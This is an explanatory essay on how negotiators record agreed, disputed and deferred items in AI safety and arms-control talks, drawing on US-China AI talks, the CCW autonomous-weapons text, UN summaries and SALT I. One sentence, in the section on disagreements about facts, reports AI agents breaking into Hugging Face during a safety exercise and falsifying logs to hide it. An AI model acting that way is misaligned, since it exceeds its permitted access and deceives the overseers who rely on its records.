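# Recording partial agreements in international AI safety negotiations

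## What is a partial agreement, and what must its record show?

A partial agreement is the outcome of a negotiation in which the parties accept some items and leave others disputed, deferred or open to different readings. Its record is any document that states what the parties did and did not agree on, whether or not they signed it. It may be a treaty, a joint statement, a chair's notes or one side's press release. Many of the people who later rely on the record did not attend the negotiation and have only the document to go by. They include officials who take over from the negotiators, engineers at the companies concerned and other governments deciding whether to join.

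In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about artificial intelligence (AI) incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would pass on. The two governments had agreed that the channel should exist but had not, at least in public, agreed what would go through it.

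### Who negotiates, and over what

States negotiate AI safety measures with one another, with AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in international bodies such as the United Nations. Much of the discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A commitment about frontier AI may therefore cover different systems next year, even if its wording stays the same. Negotiations usually cover five items.

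Incident notification is a promise to warn the other side when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and thought its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

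In testing before release, a developer or government agency checks a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected to "exchange best practices" with China on such tests, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. An exchange of practices does not commit either side to run a test or to hold back a model that fails one.

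Human control of military use requires people to stay in charge of decisions about force when armed forces use AI. A person can make a decision, approve it or merely have some part in it, and it matters which of these the parties mean. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying after the November 2026 summit that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions, which would be true under all three arrangements.

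Securing model weights means protecting them from theft. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The subject is awkward between rivals because each may suspect the other of being the most likely thief.

Limits on training compute would cap the size of a training run. Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI system, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For a training run the count is roughly

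number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak actually reached × seconds of training.

Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they work at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The run would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over a limit of 10²⁵ but under a limit of 10²⁶.

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, such as counting its chips or metering its electricity. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party keeps its commitment. Two governments can accept the same chip count for a training run and still reach different verdicts, because they assume different chip speeds or a different length of training.

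### Four things to disagree about

Two governments may fail to agree on incident notification because they want different things. One wants warnings, while the other would rather not disclose its accidents. In that case, only bargaining or persuasion will help.

Or the parties may mean different things by the same word. Triolo thought the likely trigger for a warning was an autonomous AI agent (a program that pursues a task with little supervision) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in the same VOA report, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that enters a foreign server and damages nothing would call for a warning on Triolo's reading but probably not on Chan's. Governments could agree to report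 "serious incidents" with these two readings in mind and discover the difference only when the first intrusion goes unreported. To prevent this, negotiators would have to write a definition.

Governments may also disagree about facts. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divided incidents into two kinds: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks. Two governments could adopt her division and still disagree about which kind a given intrusion was. Evidence can settle that dispute if it is preserved. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs.

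Finally, the parties may agree on aims, words and facts but disagree on whether to be bound at all. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's government had already accepted the incident channel, so he seems to have objected to rules, particularly global ones, more than to contact with Beijing.

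A note that "the parties differed on incident notification" fits all four situations, so negotiators at the next meeting could not tell from it whether to bring concessions, a glossary, log files or a different type of document.

### The status of each item

An item can leave a negotiation in one of five conditions:

- agreed: the parties accept the same words and, as far as anyone can tell, give them the same meaning;
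- agreed in wording but read differently: the parties accept the same words and attach different meanings to them;
- disputed, with positions stated: the parties disagree, and the record sets out what each of them holds;
- deferred: the parties raised the item and put it off;
- not discussed: nobody raised it.

Wording that the parties read differently is sometimes deliberate. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, a legal study, notes that people drew conflicting inferences about what the parties had intended in the Allied agreements of the Second World War at Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam, and uses the phrase "a calculated ambiguity". Negotiators who need a text quickly may well prefer a vague phrase to an open quarrel, but this leaves the difficulty to whoever later has to apply the phrase.

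Omissions are harder to deal with than ambiguity. If a document lists only what the parties agreed, a reader cannot tell whether they disputed a missing item, postponed it, never mentioned it or settled it in confidence. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry left many subjects out of its published account of the Shenzhen summit, including the trade truce, American controls on chip exports and the scandal around the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. American statements help explain two of these omissions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about trade, and Bessent, as Rediff reported, said that the Huang affair had not come up. The omission of chip controls, on which a new US rule took effect that same day, could mean that the two sides argued about them, postponed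 them or never discussed them.

The unanswered questions about the incident channel have the same defect. Outsiders could not tell from the September announcement alone whether the negotiators had disagreed on the threshold for a warning, left it for their next meeting, or not yet considered it.

To avoid this, a record needs an entry for every item that either side raised, with its status. The entry for a disputed item needs to give each side's position and, where possible, which of the four kinds of disagreement applies. The entry for a deferred item needs to give when the parties plan to return to it. The record should also include a short list of subjects the parties did not take up. Readers also need to know who endorses the text, which depends on the type of document.

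### Who has to consent to the wording

Documents form a ladder, from a treaty at the top to one party's own account at the bottom.

| Document | Who must consent to the wording | Force in international law |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | As a rule, all the states that draw it up; each then decides whether to be bound | Binding on those that consent |
| Joint political commitment | Every participant | None of its own |
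| Political commitment by one party | Only the state or company that makes it | Normally none |
| Chair's summary | Only the chair | None of its own |
| Readout | Only the party that issues it | None of its own |

Agreements lower on this ladder can lose legal force without losing shared wording. Parties can negotiate the wording of a joint political commitment as hard as that of a treaty, and the commitment is equally good evidence of what they were willing to say together.

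A treaty is a written international agreement governed by international law, whatever its title and whether it is in one document or several. The *1986 VCLTIO* (1986), the Vienna convention on treaties that involve international organisations, uses this definition, so organisations as well as states can be parties to a treaty. Negotiators first settle the text. Each state then consents to be bound, for instance by ratification, sometimes with a reservation that excludes or changes a provision's legal effect for that state.

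A political commitment is a public promise by a state or company that is not legally binding. Lawyers often use the term more narrowly. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), guidelines written for the legal committee of the Organization of American States, uses it only for agreements, which excludes a promise by one party alone. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, is working on a still narrower category, which its drafting committee defined in 2026. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), by the committee's chair, sets out the definition. The agreement must be in writing, its participants must be states or international organisations, and the agreement "as such" must have no binding effect under international law. Ministries, government agencies and cities can take part, but the committee deliberately excluded private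 entities. A promise by an AI developer to a government therefore falls outside the Commission's project, and it binds the company only if some other law, such as contract law, makes it binding.

Documents to which the parties never consented rank below these. One is the chair's summary, an account of a meeting that the chair issues on their own responsibility. The co-chairs of the Montreux Document Forum (2017), which deals with private military companies, wrote that their summary was their "sole responsibility" and did not claim to reflect a consensus. The parties may later adopt such a summary. One United Nations committee asked for a summary on its chair's responsibility and planned to consider it afterwards for adoption.

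A readout is one party's published account of a meeting, which nobody else has to approve. After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the US government's new name for AI, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). A readout is good evidence of what its issuer wants people to believe about the meeting, but much weaker evidence of what the other side accepted.

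### When the parties disagree about the rung

It is not always obvious which rung a document is on, and its title is weak evidence. Fife pointed to Somalia v. Kenya at the International Court of Justice as a reminder that lawyers must look past a label such as "memorandum of understanding". Verbs are a better clue. Hollis associates "shall", "must" and "undertake" with treaties, and "should", "intend" and "expect" with political commitments, but warns that no particular words automatically make a text one or the other.

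The simplest remedy is to state in the document that it is not binding under international law. Fife's committee called such a statement "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention, but declined to treat it as conclusive because other provisions may contradict it. For example, a document could disclaim legal force but later include a clause sending disputes to a tribunal.

States also apply different tests for whether a document is legally binding. Some look at what the authors intended, others at what the subject matter, text and context objectively indicate. Hollis notes that the two tests usually give the same answer, but can differ when a document reads like a treaty and its authors said at the time that they did not want one. One state may then believe the document creates a legal obligation while the other believes it is a political promise, even though both accepted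 every word. Hollis advises a state in doubt to ask its partners what they think the document is, and not to sign until the answers match.

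## How are open points marked in drafts, summaries and expert reports?

Most of the documents that a negotiation produces are unsigned. Delegates work from drafts, chairs summarize meetings in their own name, and governments commission expert reports to establish the facts beforehand. Each kind of document marks open points in its own ways, some of them very precise. Readers usually also want to know who disagrees, how strongly and why, but a single document rarely includes all of that.

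### Marking a sentence in a draft

Suppose two states are drafting a rule on incident notification. The same invented sentence could appear in the draft in four ways.

| Marking | Sentence in the draft | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Each party shall notify the other of a serious AI incident [within 24 hours]. | At least one party does not accept the deadline |
| Alternatives | Each party shall notify the other of a serious AI incident within [24] [72] hours. | Two deadlines are under discussion |
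| Attribution | Each party shall notify the other of a serious AI incident within [24 (State A)] [72 (State B)] hours. | Which state wants which deadline |
| Ad referendum | Each party shall notify the other of a serious AI incident within 48 hours (State B: ad referendum). | The negotiators accept 48 hours, but State B's government has yet to confirm |

The brackets in the first row do not show why State B has not agreed. It might want a longer deadline or none, or it might have no objection to 24 hours and be holding out for a concession elsewhere in the text. The number of brackets also does not show how far apart the parties are, because twenty pairs around dates and commas may be quicker to resolve than a single pair around "shall", which can decide whether there is an obligation at all.

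Listing the alternatives shows the range of the dispute, and attribution adds who holds which position. However, a state named beside "72" will find it harder to move to 48 without seeming to give in, so a chair who wants states to shift their positions has a reason to leave the names out.

"Ad referendum" is Latin for "subject to referral". The negotiator accepts the wording but must refer it to their government for confirmation, and ministers may refuse. A representative can also sign a whole treaty ad referendum. Under Article 12 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a signature becomes a full one if the state later confirms it.

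### Settling items together or one at a time

A sentence without brackets may still be open, depending on the rule the parties follow for the whole text. Negotiators often work on the basis that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, because this lets them trade concessions across items. Suppose that, on a single scale of net benefit, incident notification is worth +3 to State A and −1 to State B, while a common standard for securing model weights is worth −1 to A and +3 to B. If they settle each item separately, B refuses the first and A refuses the second. As a package, the two items are worth +2 to each state, and both accept.

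The same rule can also prevent an agreement. If each item were worth +1 to both states, they could adopt both items at once. But if the two items were tied to a limit on training compute worth −5 to B, B would reject the whole package (1 + 1 − 5 = −3), including the two items it wants. Settling each item separately would secure both, but A would then have less to offer B in return for the compute limit.

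Under the package rule, an unbracketed sentence means only that nobody objects for now, provided the rest is acceptable. If the parties settle items separately, the same sentence records a decision. The drafters should therefore state which rule applies.

### The rolling text on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how much disagreement a draft's brackets can leave out. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus and last adopted a protocol in 2003. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that consensus gives any state intent on blocking progress a de facto veto.

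In 2023 the parties gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) a new mandate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention. The group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording deferred what was probably the parties' largest disagreement, whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

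The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a rolling text, a draft that the chair revises after each round of comments. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he had built it from states' own proposals and positions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions of the text between November 2024 and September 2025 alone.

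The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, has five parts and only one pair of brackets, around a phrase that would limit the description of LAWS to the scope of the CCW and the elements in the text. States that feared the description would be used in other forums presumably wanted the phrase, but the brackets don't show which states supported or opposed it. The rest of the text looks settled, but within nine months at least three unbracketed passages were in dispute.

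The first concerned human control. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over LAWS. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States rejected the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak. In September, the Turkish delegate and in den Bosch both spoke of "control and human judgment". If that is the final wording, the text keeps "control", but "human" now clearly describes only the judgment.

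In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September 2026 that he had removed another passage, a much-revised paragraph, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. It was very probably the paragraph in the December text under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or otherwise acquiring LAWS that no one could use lawfully, because Austria, which like Brazil regretted the deletion, said the removed paragraph had dealt with manufacturing. The group lost the provision because it could not choose between "shall" and "should". Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. In den Bosch said the subject might return in negotiations on a future instrument, but someone who read only the adopted report would not know that the paragraph had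 existed.

The definition also changed. In December, it described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The report the group adopted on 4 September describes a combination "operating together". In den Bosch said that the new words had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Aurel Sari doubted this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In his example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it. "Operating together" is looser. Because the definition also depends on what a combination can do, Sari argued, sensors and other assets that merely might feed into an attack could count as parts of a weapon system and need legal review. If he is right, the group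 agreed on wording that its members read differently.

The draft's rules allowed all of these changes. The December text opened with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", and described its wording as provisional. Unbracketed text was therefore text on which the chair thought consensus was within reach, and delegations could still reopen any line.

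A clean text also does not show what has been removed. Some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Readers can find such omissions only by comparing versions, and they usually cannot learn the reasons, because delegations discussed the hardest paragraphs in informal sessions. Varella noted that the informal sessions in March took place without civil society organisations present.

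### What the group put on record outside the text

By its last day the group had moved some of its disagreements out of the draft and into the meeting record. A United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out how it understood the definition. He said that what a system can do matters and its intended purpose is irrelevant. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. This statement is unusually helpful to later readers because it rules out an interpretation that some delegation, which he did not name, had wanted.

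Turkey then named itself. Its delegate said that Turkey could join the consensus on certain understandings:

- "must" in the text refers only to obligations that each state already has, which matters to Turkey because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war;
- references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control;
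- the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

Turkey asked for the statement to be included in the meeting's record and posted on the Convention's website, and the chair agreed. The statement gives the objector, the disputed paragraphs and the reasons, which no bracket in the draft had done, but anyone who reads only the adopted report will miss it.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. At the United Nations preparatory meeting a few days later, Russia welcomed the report but said its position had not changed. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria accepted the same report although it fell "quite below our expectations", and complained that a few delegations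 had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the report to serve as the basis for negotiating a treaty. Consensus in the CCW means that no party objected strongly enough to stop adoption, so it doesn't show which states like a text and which tolerate it for opposite reasons.

A vote shows which states oppose a proposal. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. Løvold lists the five as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. But a vote records each state's position only as yes, no or abstain. In September, according to The Express Tribune, the campaign funder Lex International had counted India among the main opponents of negotiations, yet India was not one of the five.

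### How the Review Conference deferred the question

The CCW's Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relayed a Swiss broadcaster's report, conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate" for the same mandate.

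Thöni wrote only of "some delegations", so outsiders again had to supply the names. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. According to the Swiss report, both the United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement. Both accounts can be true, since a state can oppose an outcome without blocking it, but the mandate does not show whether a state blocked negotiations or only opposed a binding agreement.

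The group now has two years to develop an instrument and must also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Nakamitsu as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are fair, because the question was deferred. The parties recorded the deferral properly by naming the question, assigning it to a particular body and setting a time limit, but they did not record how many of them wanted a different answer.

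### What a chair's summary leaves out

Any delegation can demand brackets around disputed text in a draft, but one or two people decide which disagreements a chair's summary mentions. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ended with such a summary. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Delegates did not negotiate a text, and governments did not have to decide whether to endorse one, as they would with an AI summit declaration.

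CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, though accounts of the Dialogue's attendance differ.

The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In short, they are:

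- AI could bring great benefits, provided that societies weigh them against the risks and build the capacity to use AI as well as access to it;
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them requires investment and cooperation;
- developers and governments must consider human rights, and particularly the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system;
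- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to bring different approaches together.

The passage names no disagreement. The words "emerging" and "observed" also protect the co-chairs, because a government that rejects one of the four points can say that it had not converged yet. Most of the points are so general that few governments would want to reject them. The second is close to a statement of fact. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Governments disagree about who should pay to change that, under what conditions and with whose chips, and the four points address none of these questions.

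One of the Dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The list reduces this theme mainly to a call for approaches that work together across countries, with nothing on testing models before release, reporting incidents or limiting compute. Anyone planning the next session, in New York in May 2027, cannot tell whether the participants disagreed on these subjects or barely raised them. The gaps in China's account of the Shenzhen summit leave the same uncertainty.

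Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), another account of the same meeting, helps a little. Five coalitions of civil society organisations published it on 31 July and listed what they wanted the co-chairs to write. Several of their requests concern matters that the four areas do not cover.

| Subject | What the coalitions asked for | In the four areas of convergence |
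|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | A statement that it already applies to the design, sale and use of AI | A general call to respect, protect and promote human rights |
| Dangerous uses | Bans or moratoria, with examples such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring | Nothing |
| Precaution | A precautionary approach as the baseline for development and deployment | Nothing beyond weighing opportunities against risks |
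| Liability | Global cooperation on tracing harms and dividing responsibility | Nothing |

A statement that human rights law already applies to AI implies that states have duties now. A promise to consider human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle is weaker, and some states could accept it while denying that the law already applies.

The coalitions also wrote of "clear or emerging consensus" in favour of prohibiting certain uses. The co-chairs used almost the same adjective but listed no prohibitions. This difference does not prove that the co-chairs suppressed anything, because the coalitions' document is as selective as the co-chairs' list. It combines what the coalitions had heard with gaps they had identified and their own demands. The comparison shows which subjects a reader should check against other evidence, such as the session transcripts. These include the transcript of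 the closing plenary, whose title, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, may have encouraged speakers to dwell on common ground.

A summary also cannot record the views of those who stayed away. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, noted that the United States was absent and that the discussion largely left out the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance. The co-chairs therefore saw convergence only among the participants, on the subjects they discussed. This convergence is weak evidence of what the United States would accept, which limits its use for frontier AI because the largest AI developers are American.

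### How expert reports state disagreement

Experts can disagree about the evidence while their governments disagree about policy, and a good record separates the two. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, does this by letting its expert writers decide on the content. Governments and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but no government has to accept the text.

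The International AI Safety Report usually describes disagreement by grouping opinions. In the first edition, published in January 2025, some experts thought it implausible that humans could lose control of AI systems, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This shows policymakers the range of opinion and hints at the last group's reasoning, but it doesn't show how many of the 96 contributing experts held each view. A government might treat two experts who thought loss of control likely as outliers, but it could hardly do so with forty.

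About thirty countries and international organisations, including China and the United Kingdom, backed the second edition in February 2026. The United States declined, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. Backing means support for the exercise and does not bind a government to the findings. Declining is just as hard to interpret, since a government may dislike the conclusions, the process or the idea of an international report.

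The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal connection to governments. The General Assembly created it in 2025, in the same resolution that created the Global Dialogue, and asked it for annual reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Both countries objected to the panel before it had reported anything, so their votes cannot show what they thought of its findings.

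The panel presented a preliminary report at the opening of the July Dialogue. According to Aneja and Gupta, it acknowledged a growing gap between what AI systems can do and the methods for managing their risks, and expressed concern that countries were regulating AI in increasingly different ways. They criticised it for seldom identifying the companies and governments responsible for the harms it described. According to the Global Network Initiative readout, the panel also said it is questionable whether existing liability rules can hold multinational companies to account for harm from their AI products. "Questionable" could mean that the members all agreed the evidence was thin, or that some thought the rules adequate and others did not. More research would help in the first case, but in the second a policymaker would need to hear both arguments.

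The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has procedures for both kinds of disagreement. To record disagreement in the science, its authors rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The separate ratings let a reader tell a finding with little evidence from one with plenty of evidence that points in different directions. They would remove the doubt about "questionable", but they do not identify the scientists on each side.

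At the final stage of an IPCC report, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to check that the wording still fits the underlying chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole. If they cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC's rules require them to explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. Scientific differences go into the document concerned, where appropriate, and differences over policy or procedure go into the report of the session.

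Recording dissent on request lets a government disagree with one finding in an AI report under its own name, without withdrawing its support from the whole exercise or blocking everyone else. But the government has to ask, and everyone may prefer to delete the passage. In April 2014, at a session in Berlin, delegates could not agree on figures that grouped countries' greenhouse gas emissions by national income, which touched on who should cut emissions most. They removed the figures from the summary. The authors kept them in the underlying report, but nothing in the summary indicates that they are missing.

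## How have rival states recorded disagreement in one document?

Governments can record their agreements and disagreements in a single document. The United States did this twice in 1972, with China in February and with the Soviet Union in May. The Soviet case is the better test of how such a record holds up, because the two sides were arguing over it within three years and the US government has since declassified much of what its officials said about it in private.

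President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* on long-range missile launchers in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced both this agreement and the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. In the *Interim Agreement*, the two sides agreed that for five years they would not start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that could reach each other's territory. Most of these launchers were silos, reinforced shafts in the ground.

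The negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles because launchers were easier to monitor, as Sidney Graybeal, a former US arms-control official, told senators (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). Each side relied on its "national technical means", such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

Both governments also promised in Article II not to convert launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones. The United States wanted this clause because it feared the Soviet Union would fill its silos with larger missiles. But the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant.

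### Three degrees of consent

An attachment to the agreement sorts further points by how far the parties had accepted them.

| Type of entry | How the delegations made it | Who accepted it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | The heads of both delegations initialled a written text | Both sides | Silo dimensions will not be "significantly increased" |
| Common understanding | One delegation made a statement and the other replied | Both sides, to the extent of the reply | "Significantly increased" means by no more than 10–15 percent |
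| Unilateral statement | One delegation put its own position on the record | Only the side that made it | The US view of what counts as a heavy missile |

All three examples concern the growth of Soviet missiles. Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, who led the US and Soviet delegations, initialled the sentence on silos as Agreed Statement C. On the same day, Smith said that the parties read "significantly increased" as limiting any increase to 10–15 percent of present dimensions, and Semenov replied that this corresponded to the Soviet understanding.

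The delegations could not agree on how large a missile had to be to count as heavy. The US delegation therefore stated, with regret, that it would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. It had just obtained a numerical definition of "significantly" for silos, but it offered none for missiles.

The White House's version of the attachment has only two main headings. It groups the initialled statements and the common understandings as "agreed interpretations" and lists the unilateral statements separately. This division is probably the more important one, since it separates what both sides had accepted from what only one had said.

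Even so, a heading can overstate how much the parties accepted. The ABM Treaty allowed test radars only at current test ranges or others the parties agreed on. The US delegation listed the current ranges, naming one in the Soviet Union, near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation replied that there was a common understanding of what test ranges were, and that national means of verification could identify them. The White House printed the exchange under "common understandings", although the Soviet side had neither confirmed nor denied the list.

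In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the list. When the United States raised the matter, the Soviet side said a range had already existed there in 1972. Semenov's reply on silos had accepted a specific figure, but the reply on test ranges did little more than acknowledge the subject.

### What the 15 percent measured

The figure for silos also turned out to be less exact than it looked. A silo is roughly a cylinder with diameter d and depth h, so its volume is

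V = (π/4) × d² × h.

If "dimensions" may grow by 15 percent, the effect on volume depends on which dimensions the parties meant:

- depth alone: 1.15, an increase of 15 percent;
- diameter alone: 1.15² ≈ 1.32, an increase of 32 percent;
- both: 1.15³ ≈ 1.52, an increase of 52 percent.

In March 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger acknowledged that the two sides had never fully defined whether the limit applied in all directions or just one, according to the declassified minutes of the National Security Council (1975). Paul Nitze, a member of the US delegation, had told Congress in 1972 that the negotiating background allowed 15 percent in one dimension, or possibly in a combination of the two, but not the full 15 percent in both. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) quotes his testimony. A reader who had only the attachment could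 not have known of Nitze's reading, and the Soviet side had not accepted it in that document.

### Statements the other side rejected

The one Soviet unilateral statement in the attachment concerned submarines. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44. On 17 May Semenov said that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50. He added that if the allies exceeded the number they had in service or under construction at signature, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase.

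Smith replied a week later that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Both men repeated their positions on the day of signing. The exchange did not settle the dispute, but the Soviet Union could not later claim that the United States had accepted its argument by staying silent.

The attachment includes no Soviet reply to the American statement on heavy missiles, although the Soviet delegation had objected to this statement too. The State Department wrote in a July 1979 report, reprinted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that the Soviet side had "made clear that they did not agree". Readers of the attachment could easily have taken the missing reply for consent, or at least indifference. When one party rejects another's unilateral statement, the record should include the rejection beside the statement.

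### The SS-19

The Soviet Union soon tested the American statement by deploying the SS-19 to replace its light SS-11. The Heritage Foundation put the SS-11's volume at 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's at about 100, an increase of 45 percent. A Defense Department paper attached to *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), a White House memorandum, put the increase at about 50 percent. The SS-19 was "significantly greater" on either figure, in any ordinary sense of the words.

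The silos had hardly changed. Carl Duckett of the CIA told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had deepened some by 15 percent, but that these were narrower and so had less volume. Kissinger thought Soviet engineers had simply made better use of the space, which he considered legal. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger said that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else," and agreed that the Soviet Union had violated the one at issue but not the treaty.

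Schlesinger also noticed that the statement was more awkward for the United States, which was planning its own missile, the MX. Kissinger said the MX would be in the same class as the SS-19 and would fit into existing American silos. Schlesinger said that deploying it would violate a statement that the United States had accepted and the Soviet Union had not.

Another American statement gave the Soviet Union a defence against a charge of violating the ABM Treaty. The treaty prohibited testing air-defence radars against strategic missiles, but the United States had said that it read this ban as exempting radars that only tracked missiles for range safety or measurement. When American intelligence suspected in 1975 that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar during missile tests, Kissinger observed that this might violate the treaty without violating the American statement. A government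 that publishes its reading of a rule makes it harder for itself to complain later about conduct that the reading allows.

The Defense Department's paper was harsher on the SS-19 than Kissinger had been. It found no violation of Article II or of the limit on silos, but it did find "utter disregard" for the American statement. It also suggested that the deployment circumvented Article II, because on the Soviet reading a "light" missile could be made almost as large as the existing heavy ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that opposed much of the government's approach, accused the Soviet Union of exploiting the gaps in the agreement, but conceded that missiles like the SS-19 had offended the spirit of SALT I as Americans defined it, "but not its letter". The conclusion that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement is fairly safe, because both the critics and the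 officials they criticised reached it.

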